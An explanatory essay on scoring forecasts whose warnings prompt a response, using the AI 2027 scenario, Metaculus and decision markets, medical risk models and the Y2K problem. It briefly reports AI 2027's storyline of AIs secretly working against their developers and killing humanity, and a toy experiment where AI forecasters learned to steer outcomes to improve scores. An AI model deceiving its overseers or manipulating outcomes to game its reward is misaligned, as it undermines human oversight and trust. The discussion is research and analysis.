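A story about the future can also serve as a record, though with some fields missing. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the detailed scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and hoped its concrete predictions would let people judge years later who had been right. In the scenario, AI systems take over programming in early 2027 and then improve themselves until they far exceed the best humans at every mental task. Staff at the leading company find signs that the AIs are working against them. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep racing China or slow down.

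The story has an ending for each vote. In the "race" ending, AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and humanity survives. The vote to slow down is a response, so the endings resemble a pair of conditional forecasts, but each describes one outcome without giving its probability. Anyone who read the slowdown ending as a forecast would conclude that slowing down removes the danger, which the writers did not believe. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the writers, agrees that humanity gets luckier in that ending than it should. Lifland says they tried to write a slowdown ending that depended less on a few months being enough to make AI safe, but found nothing realistic. They included two endings partly to avoid seeming more certain of disaster than they were.

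If no catastrophe comes by 2030, people may dispute whether *AI 2027* was a prediction or a warning. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, not exhortation. But *What you can do about AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project, the organization behind the scenario, asks how people can avoid the scenario's "race" ending and tells them to act urgently. Kokotajlo and colleagues could settle the matter in advance by stating the probability of a slowdown and the probability of catastrophe with and without one.

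The date caused an argument much sooner. On November 22, 2025, the authors added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The modal year is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. Suppose a forecaster puts 10% on 2026, 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028, 10% on 2029 and the rest on later years. Her modal year is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will arrive after 2027.

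Earlier texts support this note, although one added as the date approaches could be an attempt to escape a miss. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists dated statements going back years, including one from February 2025 in which Kokotajlo gave a median of 2028. Lifland's median at publication was 2031. The same post says that newspapers exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds by comparing the old modal year with new medians. It also acknowledges that the authors had not reported the old medians very prominently. The readers' mistake was understandable, since the scenario was named after a year.

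In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. For 15 numerical predictions, they estimated how fast real progress was compared with the scenario. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was only 74.5%.

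The overall figure depends on how the grader combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer the lower figures because they consider computing power less informative about AI progress than the other categories, which is a sensible reason. Still, a forecaster who names the method in the original record cannot be accused of picking it to suit the results.

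Another prediction was hard to grade because its published graph contained an error. The prediction concerned time horizons, the length of programming task that AI can complete at a given success rate. Real progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasting model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph. The forecasters reported both figures. The second should count toward a track record, because the curve was the forecast readers saw.

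A footnote written in advance helped with a different doubtful case. The scenario predicted that by late 2025 AI systems in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as some from 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The footnote had limited the prediction to behavior that users did not encourage, and users had partly encouraged Grok's, so the forecasters left the case undecided. The exception would have deserved no weight if they had thought of it only after the incident.

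Lifland and Kokotajlo later added that, as of July 2026, a preliminary analysis of newer data put the pace closer to 75%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and method. They had dropped some of the oldest predictions from the comparison, so the rise since February does not come only from faster progress. Their biggest error was a prediction about how much the public would be thinking about AI, as measured by a particular survey. AI seemed much more prominent than a year before, so they wondered whether the survey was a poor measure, but they still counted the prediction as an error.

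A grader can score all of these predictions whichever ending follows, because they concern the months before the committee votes. If governments slow AI down in 2027 and nothing terrible happens, the scenario's figures for 2025 and 2026 will be as right or wrong as they are now. These figures test the scenario's assumptions about how fast AI improves. They are much weaker evidence about whether such AI would kill almost everyone, so accurate predictions about revenue and programming should not add much confidence in the race ending.

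### Old forecasts that state no condition

Most warnings come without a record like this, so someone who scores them years later has to decide what they meant. The rule for deciding should not depend on how events turned out. A forecast counts as unconditional unless its original text states a condition, and if the text can be read either way, the scorer records the forecast as ambiguous. The original text includes footnotes and supplements published at the time, but not interviews given after the deadline.

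"An attack is 70% likely by 2029" is unconditional under this rule. "Unless AI companies monitor their customers, an attack is 70% likely by 2029" is a no-response forecast. "We are on course for an attack by 2029" is ambiguous, because it could mean either that an attack will happen or that one would happen if nobody responded. The scorer should keep ambiguous forecasts on the list, record both readings, and report how many there are. If most of a forecaster's misses are ambiguous, her record shows little about her accuracy.

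The rule will sometimes be unfair. A reader of *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* commented that many unconditional predictions are about the "default trajectory", what will happen if things carry on as they are. He is probably right about what many forecasters mean. But reading every forecast without a stated condition that way would excuse almost every miss, because people nearly always respond to a risk in some way, and nobody can check years later what a forecaster meant. The forecaster could have avoided the problem by stating the condition in the forecast.

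In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the *AI 2027* team admit they had not made clear whether their dates for AI milestones allowed for government action to slow AI down. Their supplementary materials implied that the dates did, but some of the team had been assuming the opposite. The rule goes by the published text, so those earlier forecasts count as unconditional. The team have since edited the materials, so a scorer needs an archived copy of the originals.

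From August 2026, their forecasts apply only if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". Stating the condition is an improvement, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether it held, because some company will always have delayed a release for testing and some government will have restricted chip sales. A condition such as "no government halts the training of large AI models for more than three months" would be easier to judge.

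## Scoring forecasts that depend on how people respond

A forecaster who records a warning in full publishes three probabilities: that people will respond, that the harm will occur if they do, and that it will occur if they don't. After the deadline, the scorer grades the forecast of the response and the harm forecast whose condition came true. The scorer voids the other harm forecast, removing it from scoring.

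Suppose the forecaster puts the chance that the companies respond at 60%, and the chance of harm at 50% if they don't and 10% if they do. The companies respond and no harm follows. She scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 on the response and (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 on the harm. Her 50% is not scored, because it applied only if the companies didn't respond. A rival also puts the chance of a response at 60%, but he thinks the danger is mostly hype and puts the chance of harm at 2% without a response and 1% with one. The table gives both forecasters' scores on the harm for each possible outcome.

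| What happens | Forecaster's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| Response, no harm | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Response, harm | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| No response, no harm | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| No response, harm | 0.25 | 0.96 |

The first row shows what happened, and there he beats her by less than 0.01. That is weak evidence against her 10%, since a correct 10% forecast still means no harm nine times out of ten. With enough similar cases, a scorer could tell 10% from 1%. If the true figure were 10%, the chance of 29 responses in a row without harm would be less than 5%. But no number of such cases would test their main disagreement, which is whether the risk without a response was 50% or 2%. She thinks the response reduced the risk by 40 percentage points, and he thinks it reduced it by one.

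Voiding the 50% forecast is fair to both of them. Counting it as a miss would give her a score of 0.25 for a claim about a situation that never arose, and counting it as a success would assume that the response worked. The rule doesn't cover unconditional forecasts, though. If she also published her overall figure of 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 26%, the scorer grades it whether or not anyone responds.

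If a forecaster's warnings always prompt a response, all her forecasts of what would happen without one will be void, so a scorer should publish the number of void forecasts beside the average score. Scores for forecasts of the response should go in a separate column, because predicting what companies will do is a different skill from judging what criminals could do, and a combined score could hide a poor record at judging criminals.

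### The rule on forecasting sites

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public, voids forecasts in this way. Its "conditional pairs" join two existing yes-or-no questions, a parent (the condition) and a child (the outcome). Users forecast the child twice, once for each answer to the parent. When the answer to the parent is known, Metaculus annuls the forecast whose condition failed and later scores the other like an ordinary question. The parent has its own page and its own score, so a forecaster who also answers it gets all the scores in the worked example.

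In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), users gave Google's owner, Alphabet, a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in value if Microsoft's search engine Bing won 5% of the market, and a 44% chance if Bing didn't. If Bing fell short, only the 44% forecast would be scored. The post suggests pairing events that have a common cause as well as events where one leads to the other. The gap between the two forecasts may therefore reflect a common cause rather than the effect of the condition, so someone reading a pair about AI safeguards needs to check which kind it is.

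Metaculus also annuls questions when events overturn an assumption behind them, even an unstated one. These assumptions are mostly practical, such as that a data source will keep using the same method. If a forecaster could argue that her warning assumed nobody would respond, she could again invent an excuse after the fact. Metaculus advises writing into the question what happens if an assumption fails.

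On Manifold, where people bet play money on questions that other users write, only moderators and staff can now cancel a market. Cancelling returns everyone's stakes and takes back the profits of anyone who sold early, which can leave an account with a negative balance. Manifold tells users not to create markets that rely on cancellation. An ordinary user therefore cannot promise that a bet on "harm if nobody responds" will be cancelled if somebody does respond.

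A post on the site, *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, proposes a single market on every combination of decision and outcome. (Futarchy is a scheme for choosing policies by betting on their results.) In the worked example, the forecaster would give 6% to a response followed by harm, 54% to a response without harm, and 20% each to harm and no harm without a response. One of the four always happens, so nobody has to cancel any bets, and a reader can recover her 50% forecast of harm without a response by dividing 20 by 40. But the 50% remains untested. Under the logarithmic rule, another proper scoring rule, her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, a response without harm. That probability was 54%, or 0.60 × 0.90, which doesn't depend on the 50%.

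Neither approach helps with forecasts of extinction. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* uses "Will all humans die by AI?" as an example of a question that can never be resolved and so may not count toward users' rankings.

### When a conditional forecast is correct

The void rule assumes that each conditional forecast has a right answer that doesn't depend on what the forecaster publishes. Boeken and colleagues work out when that is true. They call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it gives the right probability for every response that is still possible once the forecast is public. It is counterfactually correct if it also gives the right probability for the responses that publishing it rules out. A fully correct forecast is both, but outcomes can only show whether a forecast is observationally correct.

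In the social-distancing case, no single published number could be right, but the forecaster can solve this by giving separate forecasts with and without distancing. She says that a Covid-19 surge is certain without distancing and impossible with it. The authorities read this and impose distancing, no surge follows, and both forecasts are still true. She doesn't need a self-consistent forecast because she isn't predicting what the authorities will do.

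For this to work in general, two requirements must hold. First, the forecast must affect the harm only through the response named in the condition. A warning that gave criminals the idea for an attack would break this requirement, and so would a vaguely worded condition. Second, no hidden factor can influence both the response and the harm. When both requirements hold, the probability of harm given the response is the same whatever the forecaster publishes. Boeken and colleagues call this property forecast-invariance. They prove that if a forecaster knows only which things affect which, and not how strongly, both requirements are also necessary to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists.

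The chance of an attack if companies add safeguards can depend on the tone of the forecast, even when the safeguards work equally well. Suppose half of all years are high-threat years, and companies learn which ones from secret police intelligence. With safeguards in place, the chance of an attack is 20% in a high-threat year and 4% in any other. After a mild forecast, companies add safeguards only in high-threat years, so an attack follows in 20% of the years with safeguards. After an alarming forecast, they add safeguards every year, so an attack follows in 12% of them. If the threat level were public, the forecaster could publish separate probabilities for high-threat years and other years, and 20% and 4% would both stay correct whatever the tone of the forecast.

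### How an honest forecast can score worse

Even when correct conditional forecasts exist, the usual scores can reward false ones. Suppose a government agency will choose whichever of two safeguards for banks has the lower forecast risk of an attack. The true risk is 50% under safeguard A and 75% under safeguard B. If the forecaster reports these figures, the agency picks A and her expected Brier score is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. If she reports 80% for A and 75% for B, the agency picks B and her expected score improves to 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Her false forecast for A is never scored because A isn't used. She gets a better score by making an attack more likely, because an outcome with a 75% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

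The probabilities come from an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who first set out the problem formally in 2010. If the harm is less than 50% likely under every option, the incentive reverses, because the safest option is then also the most predictable. This gives a forecaster who wants action a reason to exaggerate. Suppose she believes an attack is 12% likely without a new law and 10% likely with it, and legislators will pass the law only if it appears to cut the risk by at least 20 percentage points. If she is honest, they do nothing and her expected score is 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106. If she claims 50% without the law, they pass it, her expected score improves to 0.09, and the 50% forecast is void. Her published forecasts are then the same 50% and 10% as those of the sincere forecaster in the first example, so the void rule does not distinguish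 between them.

Switching to another ordinary scoring rule doesn't solve this. Under any useful rule, a slightly false forecast of something predictable can score better than a true forecast of something unpredictable. With the Brier score, where lower is better, a 10% forecast for an impossible event scores 0.01, while a 50% forecast for a fair coin scores 0.25. If accurate forecasts lead the decision maker to choose the unpredictable option, the forecaster scores better by being inaccurate, sometimes even about the option that is then scored. Boeken and colleagues give a general proof of this for a scorer who knows nothing about how forecasts lead to decisions and who grades each forecast on one outcome. Each of their two remedies relaxes one of these conditions.

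The first is for a decision maker who always takes the option that looks best according to the forecast. The scorer rewards the forecaster by results, for example with one point if there is no attack and nothing if there is one. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that a forecaster rewarded this way cannot gain by misleading the decision maker. In the bank example, she expects 0.50 points if she is honest and 0.25 if she steers the agency to B. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) mentions the related shortcut of asking one expert for a recommendation and tying her reward to the decision maker's interests.

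Under payment by results, any forecasts that rank A above B earn the same, including absurd ones. Boeken and colleagues add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to give the forecaster a reason to change the agency's decision. The two safeguards differ by 0.25 points, so a bonus of at most 0.2 is safe. If the bonus is 0.2 × (1 − Brier score), the honest forecaster expects 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 and the misleading one about 0.41. The scorer has to know in advance roughly how much the options differ, and the bonus rewards accuracy only in the forecast for the safeguard the agency chooses. The total is also misleading as a public grade, because most of it depends on whether an attack happened.

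The second remedy keeps accuracy as the goal but removes the reward for predictability. The expected Brier score is the forecast's squared error, (p − q)², plus q(1 − q), which a forecaster can lower by steering toward predictable cases. Boeken and colleagues estimate only the squared error, using several outcomes that followed the same response. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 similar banks a 10% chance of an attack, the banks then install a safeguard, and criminals attack four of them. Her average Brier score is 0.17. The observed rate is 20%, so the squared error is (0.20 − 0.10)² = 0.01. Subtracting a correction for luck in a small sample, 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 19, leaves about 0.002, which is very little evidence that she was wrong.

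This second score works even if forecast-invariance fails, provided some observationally correct forecast exists. But the correction divides by the number of cases minus one, so it needs at least two cases of each response that occurs. That is possible for a forecast about 20 banks but not for one about a single national law. The score also gives no information about a response that nobody tried.

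### Leaving the decision partly to chance

Economists met the same difficulty in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed as a way to choose between actions. Traders bet on what would follow each action, the decision maker takes the action with the best forecast, and bets on the others are void. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market currently puts developer A's chance at 60% and developer B's at 80%. An expert knows that 80% is correct for B but that A's real chance is 70%.

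Traders in such a market earn money by improving on the previous forecast. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because she had nothing to add to B's forecast. If she first pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A. The expert then collects her reward for correcting A's forecast, and her lie about B is void because B wasn't hired. Othman and Sandholm had proved that no scoring rule can prevent this when the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

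The solution is to choose the action at random, using published probabilities that can still strongly favor the better action. The decision maker then divides the resulting score by the probability of the chosen action, a method called inverse probability weighting. If an action has probability d and its forecast would earn an expected score of s, it contributes d × (s ÷ d) = s to the expected total. The forecaster therefore expects the same total as if the decision maker could test every forecast, and she gains nothing by changing the probabilities.

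Suppose the forecaster who exaggerated to get a law passed now faces legislators who pass it with 95% probability if it appears to cut the risk by at least 20 points, and with 5% probability otherwise. If she honestly reports a risk of 12% without the law and 10% with it, her expected weighted score is 0.106 + 0.09, or about 0.20. Claiming 50% instead of 12% worsens her expected score by adding (0.50 − 0.12)², or about 0.14, however much it improves the law's chances.

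Weighting could also occasionally settle the argument between the first forecaster and her rival. If the response has a 95% chance, the random draw selects "no response" one time in twenty, and the score is then multiplied by 20. If harm followed, her 50% forecast would score 0.25 × 20 = 5 and his 2% forecast would score about 19. In the other nineteen cases, the outcome would not test either forecast.

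Chen and colleagues prove that every action must have some chance of being drawn, because two experts who disagree only about an action that will never be drawn always get the same score, and no rule can favor the one who is right. If the chance is one in a thousand, the decision maker multiplies the score by a thousand, and the possible payout grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. The result also assumes that experts care only about their expected score. It covers each forecast separately, so a trader who returns to the market several times may still mislead the others early and profit from their mistakes later.

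Few important decisions can meet these terms. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) names construction projects and loans as cases where the need to randomize is a serious obstacle. Large AI decisions are even harder to randomize. A government that believed the 50% forecast would have to accept a one-in-twenty chance of leaving its banks unprotected, and follow through if that option were drawn, mainly to grade the forecast. It would get only one draw per law. Randomizing is more realistic for small, repeated decisions. An AI company could choose at random which accounts get an extra check for hacking, much as Active Site assigned its novices to work with or without LLMs. The company would learn about that check, but little about what would happen if every company dropped its safeguards together.

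Forecasters of AI harm also tend to care which decision is made. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who want a particular decision, a case that most earlier work had left out. Offsetting an expert's interest requires some idea of how large it is, which is hard to judge when the expert is a person who believes a law would save many lives or a company that expects a law to hurt its competitors.

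### Scoring forecasters against each other

Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids the lottery by having two or more forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest, in which one's gain is the others' loss. With two forecasters under the Brier score, each receives the other's score minus her own. The q(1 − q) part is the same for both and cancels, so neither benefits from an option that is easier to predict. In the bank example, a forecaster gains nothing by steering the agency to B, because her competitor is just as accurate about B. The agency can then choose the best option. Hudson proves that only zero-sum competition achieves this. In a toy experiment, AI models trained in such a contest did not learn to influence the outcome, even in settings that rewarded it. Zero-sum training also removed this behavior from models that had already learned it, faster and more fully than taking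 the reward away did.

The cancellation works best when both forecasters know the same things. An expert who knows more about one option could still gain by steering toward it, as in the example of the developers. Such a contest would also suit the first forecaster and her rival poorly, because each would expect to do best if the companies left the danger alone. She would expect to beat him by (0.50 − 0.02)², or 0.23, if nobody responded, but by only 0.008 if the companies did. He would expect the same margins in his own favor.

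### Patients who received treatment

Doctors can draw on many similar cases. They use risk models to estimate, for instance, a patient's chance of a heart attack, and then give cholesterol-lowering drugs to the patients at highest risk. If a model correctly predicts that 30% of a group would have heart attacks without the drugs, and the drugs halve the risk, only 15% will have them. The model will then appear to have overestimated the risk.

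This makes the usual checks unreliable, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show for a simplified case with two groups of patients. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then using it made no difference. Either the doctors treated the same people as before, or the change in treatment had no effect on those it reached. (A self-consistent forecast is no exception, because it becomes accurate only once people have reacted to it.)

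They also examine how well a model ranks patients, that is, how often it gives a higher risk to someone who later has a heart attack than to someone who doesn't. Suppose doctors used to treat nobody and now treat those at high risk. A worse ranking then means the model has helped, because the patients at the top of the list are having fewer heart attacks, and a better ranking means it has done harm. If doctors used to treat everybody, the reverse is true. Similarly, a scorer who knows only that accuracy fell after a warning can't tell whether the warning helped, because that depends on what people were doing before it.

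A fairer test of the model compares its forecasts with what would have happened to the treated patients if they had gone untreated. Statisticians call a forecast of such outcomes a prediction under intervention. Nobody observes these outcomes, but the scorer can estimate them from similar patients who did go untreated, using the same weighting as Chen and colleagues. Here, though, the scorer has to estimate the probability of treatment from medical records, because no lottery set it.

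Suppose the model gives each of 200 patients a 30% risk without treatment. Half of them smoke. The true untreated risk is 40% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers, so the model is right on average. Doctors treat 75 of the 100 smokers and 25 of the 100 non-smokers.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated patients | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Heart attacks among them | 10 | 15 | 25 |
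| Weight (1 ÷ chance of going untreated) | 4 | 1.33 | |
| Weighted patients | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Weighted heart attacks | 40 | 20 | 60 |

In a simple count, 25% of the untreated patients had heart attacks, which makes the model look too pessimistic. The weighted count gives 60 out of 200, or 30%, which matches the model's forecast. A scorer can weight each patient's Brier score in the same way.

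The answer depends on several assumptions, the most important being that nothing unmeasured affected both treatment and outcome. The calculation works here because the records show who smoked. If the doctors had instead treated patients who looked unwell, without recording how they looked, the untreated group would be healthier than the records suggest, and no weighting of the recorded facts would correct for it. Every kind of patient also needs some chance of going untreated, just as every action needs a chance in the lottery. If doctors had treated all the smokers, there would be no untreated smokers to count. Treatment must also mean the same thing in the forecast and in the records, the estimated chances of treatment must be about right, and one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome.

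A forecast about many similar organizations could get the same test. Suppose someone warns that AI-assisted criminals will break into 30% of the hospitals that lack a certain safeguard. A scorer could weight the hospitals without it to resemble the rest. But hospitals that had received private warnings of an attack would probably install the safeguard first. Those left without it would then be less likely to be attacked, and an accurate forecast would look exaggerated. Criminals who gave up on protected hospitals might also move to unprotected ones, which would push the observed rate above what it would have been with no safeguards anywhere. If every large AI company adopts the same safeguards before a forecast of a national blackout comes due, there are no unprotected cases left to weight, and a scorer can judge the 50% only with an outside estimate.

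## Testing whether the response prevented the harm

When everyone has responded to a danger, the only new evidence is often that the harm did not happen. Bayes' rule measures how strongly that evidence favors one theory over another. It multiplies the prior odds on the first theory against the second by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the first theory is true divided by its probability if the second is true.

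Suppose that under theory A the harm has an 80% chance of happening without a response and a 20% chance with one, while under theory B it has a 5% chance either way. The last column of the table is for someone who initially thought the two theories were equally likely.

| What happens | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio, A to B | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
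| No harm after a response | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 46% |
| No harm after inaction | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 17% |
| Harm after a response | 20% | 5% | 4 | 80% |
| Harm after inaction | 80% | 5% | 16 | 94% |

A quiet outcome after a strong response is therefore weak evidence against the warning. The forecaster can truthfully say that she expected it, but her critics expected it slightly more confidently. The ratio would rise above 1 only if A predicted less harm after a response than B did. Even if A held that the response eliminated the danger, the ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05.

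Even if A is true, the response may not have prevented harm in a particular case. Under A, 80 of every 100 cases with a response end without harm. If the response never causes harm, 20 of those 80 would have ended without harm anyway, so the response prevented harm in the other 60, or 75% of the 80. Someone who now gives A a 46% chance should therefore give the prevention claim a chance of about 0.46 × 0.75, or 34%.

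The outcome alone therefore settles little, as the preparedness paradox suggests, but there may be evidence elsewhere.

### Five tests

The most useful observations are those whose probability differs greatly between A and B. A good place to look for them is among people who did not respond. If they escaped the harm too, that counts against the prevention claim. In the example, one such case has a ratio of 0.21, and three independent cases have a combined ratio of about 0.009, which would lower 50% confidence in A to less than 1%. Three countries that escaped for the same reason count as only one case. People who seem not to have responded may also have been less exposed, been protected by other people's precautions, taken precautions without announcing them, or suffered harm without reporting it.

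Some people and organizations also respond more than others. If the response worked, those who did less should have suffered more, and finding no such pattern counts against the claim that the response prevented the harm. This comparison can mislead in either direction. Those in the most danger may respond most, like the hospitals with private warnings, which can hide the benefit of their safeguards. Well-run banks may buy safeguards and also train their staff better, which can make the safeguards look effective even if they do nothing.

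Timing is another test, because a response can prevent only harm that would have come after it. The claim that the response prevented the harm is doubtful if attacks were already falling before companies added safeguards, or if part of the danger arrived before anyone was ready and did no damage. The usual mistake is to credit the response with the effect of something else that changed in the same months. A danger may also build up for years before it does visible harm, so a quiet early period can make it seem smaller than it is.

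Few responses are perfect, so a real danger usually produces some partial failures and intercepted attempts. For example, police might arrest a gang with a working plan, or engineers might find a fault that would have stopped a power station. If a thorough search finds no such cases, that counts against the claim that the response prevented the harm. But people defending the forecast have a reason to present even trivial incidents as averted disasters, and an attack that police stopped might have failed anyway.

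In the last test, investigators check the mechanism, meaning the steps by which the danger leads to harm and the step that the response stops. They can often check each step separately, without waiting for the outcome. If a necessary step fails the check, so does the claim that the response prevented the harm. Even if every step is confirmed, the size of the harm remains uncertain, because people find ways to work around failures.

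### The year-2000 forecasts

All five tests can be applied to the year-2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 00 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest and expiry dates. The programmer Peter de Jager publicized the danger in a 1993 magazine article, "Doomsday 2000". By 1996, according to the online magazine Slate, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan was suggesting to President Clinton that the military might take charge of the repairs.

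The forecasts that followed varied widely. In March 1998 Edward Yourdon, a well-known writer on software, predicted that New York, Chicago and a dozen other cities would resemble Beirut in January 2000 and that the US government would fail. According to Archives of IT, the research firm Forrester expected serious failures in critical systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations. Senator Robert Bennett said in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect a bump in the road or a worldwide recession, as quoted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999).

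Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, was unusual in giving probabilities. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) recalls telling a university seminar in July 1998 that there was a 5% chance of serious disruption across Britain and a 15% chance of lesser but significant disruption. He gave 60% to disruption caused by business failures overseas and 20% to no measurable economic damage. The outcome was close to no measurable damage, so his 20% scores about 0.64.

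Peter Norvig, another computer scientist, expected "minimal to minor" disruption in 1999. Comparing the predictions later, he concludes that he was about right and Yourdon completely wrong. He also notes that Yourdon wrongly predicted in a 1994 book that the American programming industry would soon move abroad. Yourdon softened his Y2K forecast in October 1999, but the 1998 version was unconditional, so successful repairs do not excuse it. Norvig's forecast was good, but he made it expecting the country to spend $100 billion on upgrades, so it doesn't show what would have happened without them.

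According to *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's Y2K effort, believed the world as we knew it would have ended if nobody had done more than they had by about the start of 1998. People did much more, so the forecast's condition wasn't met and a scorer would void it. A claim that the extra work prevented the disaster he described would still need testing.

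### What people spent and what failed

The Y2K response was very expensive, though nobody knows exactly how much it cost. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) gives an official estimate of about $100 billion for American government and business. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, and the higher figure comes from a Newsweek journalist.

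The Senate committee knew of hundreds of faults after the date change, none of which caused serious disruption. The US Medicare program made $50 million in payments one day late. About 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware, and a court in Bari, Italy, erased its 1999 data. Some faults came from the repairs. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a faulty fix that stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

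In the worst case Thomas describes, a computer system in nine British hospitals began miscalculating women's dates of birth in January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some who were at high risk were told they needed no further testing. The hospitals learned of the fault only after a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

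More faults certainly occurred than anyone counted. According to the Senate committee, 32 countries, including Germany and Britain, reported no incidents to the official international website, even though reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Companies had no reason to publicize a fault they had already fixed. Underreporting could hide thousands of small faults such as wrong invoices, but it could not hide a failure as large as a national blackout.

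### The case that the danger was overstated

John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had doubted the danger before the date, argues that most of the money was wasted. His main evidence is the experience of those who did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and British and American organizations warned travelers to avoid the country. Eastern Europe, he says, almost entirely ignored the problem, and millions of small firms did nothing. All of them had only minor faults. He thinks the right policy for most systems was "fix on failure", which means repairing something after it breaks, with advance repairs only for critical systems that had to run continuously.

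eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* (2005) argues that if the Y2K repairs had solved serious problems, those problems should have appeared in the countries that made no repairs. The economist Steven Levitt, who relied on that article, made the same point in Freakonomics' *Was the Y2K threat real, imagined, or invented?* by asking whether every small business and every poor country had really caught every bug. He also asked whether anyone had tested a system beforehand and found that it would have failed catastrophically without repairs. He suspected that programmers had a reason to exaggerate the threat because they were earning unusually high pay for the repairs.

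Before January 1, 2000, Anderson noticed that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions on Y2K, while similar companies in Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, were doing nothing. "They could not both be right," he wrote. The Senate committee later recorded taxi-meter failures and land-registry faults in the Czech Republic, and lost heating in an apartment building in Korea. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with World Bank money, calculated what 50 countries spent relative to their number of automated systems. By that measure, Sweden spent $318 and Bulgaria $2, yet the center found no significant differences in outcomes between early and late starters.

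Many computers had to handle dates in 2000 before that year began, for instance in budgets and in financial years that started early. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system failed in 1999, so Quiggin argues that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

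Testing also contradicted the mechanism behind the most frightening forecasts, the failure of embedded chips. These are small processors inside elevators, power stations and factory equipment, and nobody could have replaced them in time. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. Testing at the end of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. Repairs cannot explain the difference, because the tests measured how many chips had the fault.

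### The case that repairs prevented serious failures

Martyn Thomas led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work, so he had an interest in the problem being seen as important, but he gives the best answer to Levitt's question about testing. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see what an unrepaired system would do. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried this in 1998, the reactor shut down because the computers could not recognize the date. When Chrysler tried it at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. BP's exploration business told its consultants that finding one error on its oil platforms had justified its whole Y2K program.

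These tests give more direct evidence of what would have happened without the response than almost anything else in the dispute. They show that important systems would have failed, but not how much damage would have followed. The Swedish reactor went into a safe state, and a factory whose doors fail can prop them open. Anderson surveyed the computers of Cambridge University, whose more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges resemble small and medium-sized businesses, and found no bug that would have had serious consequences if ignored until January. He wrote that a carpenter could replace a failed electronic lock with an ordinary one in half an hour.

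Anderson's survey also illustrates the main reply to Quiggin, that fixes spread from prepared users to unprepared ones. Some of the university's most expensive equipment, including its MRI scanners, would have failed without software patches, which the manufacturers had already supplied. A customer who only installed an update could therefore benefit from work that other customers had demanded.

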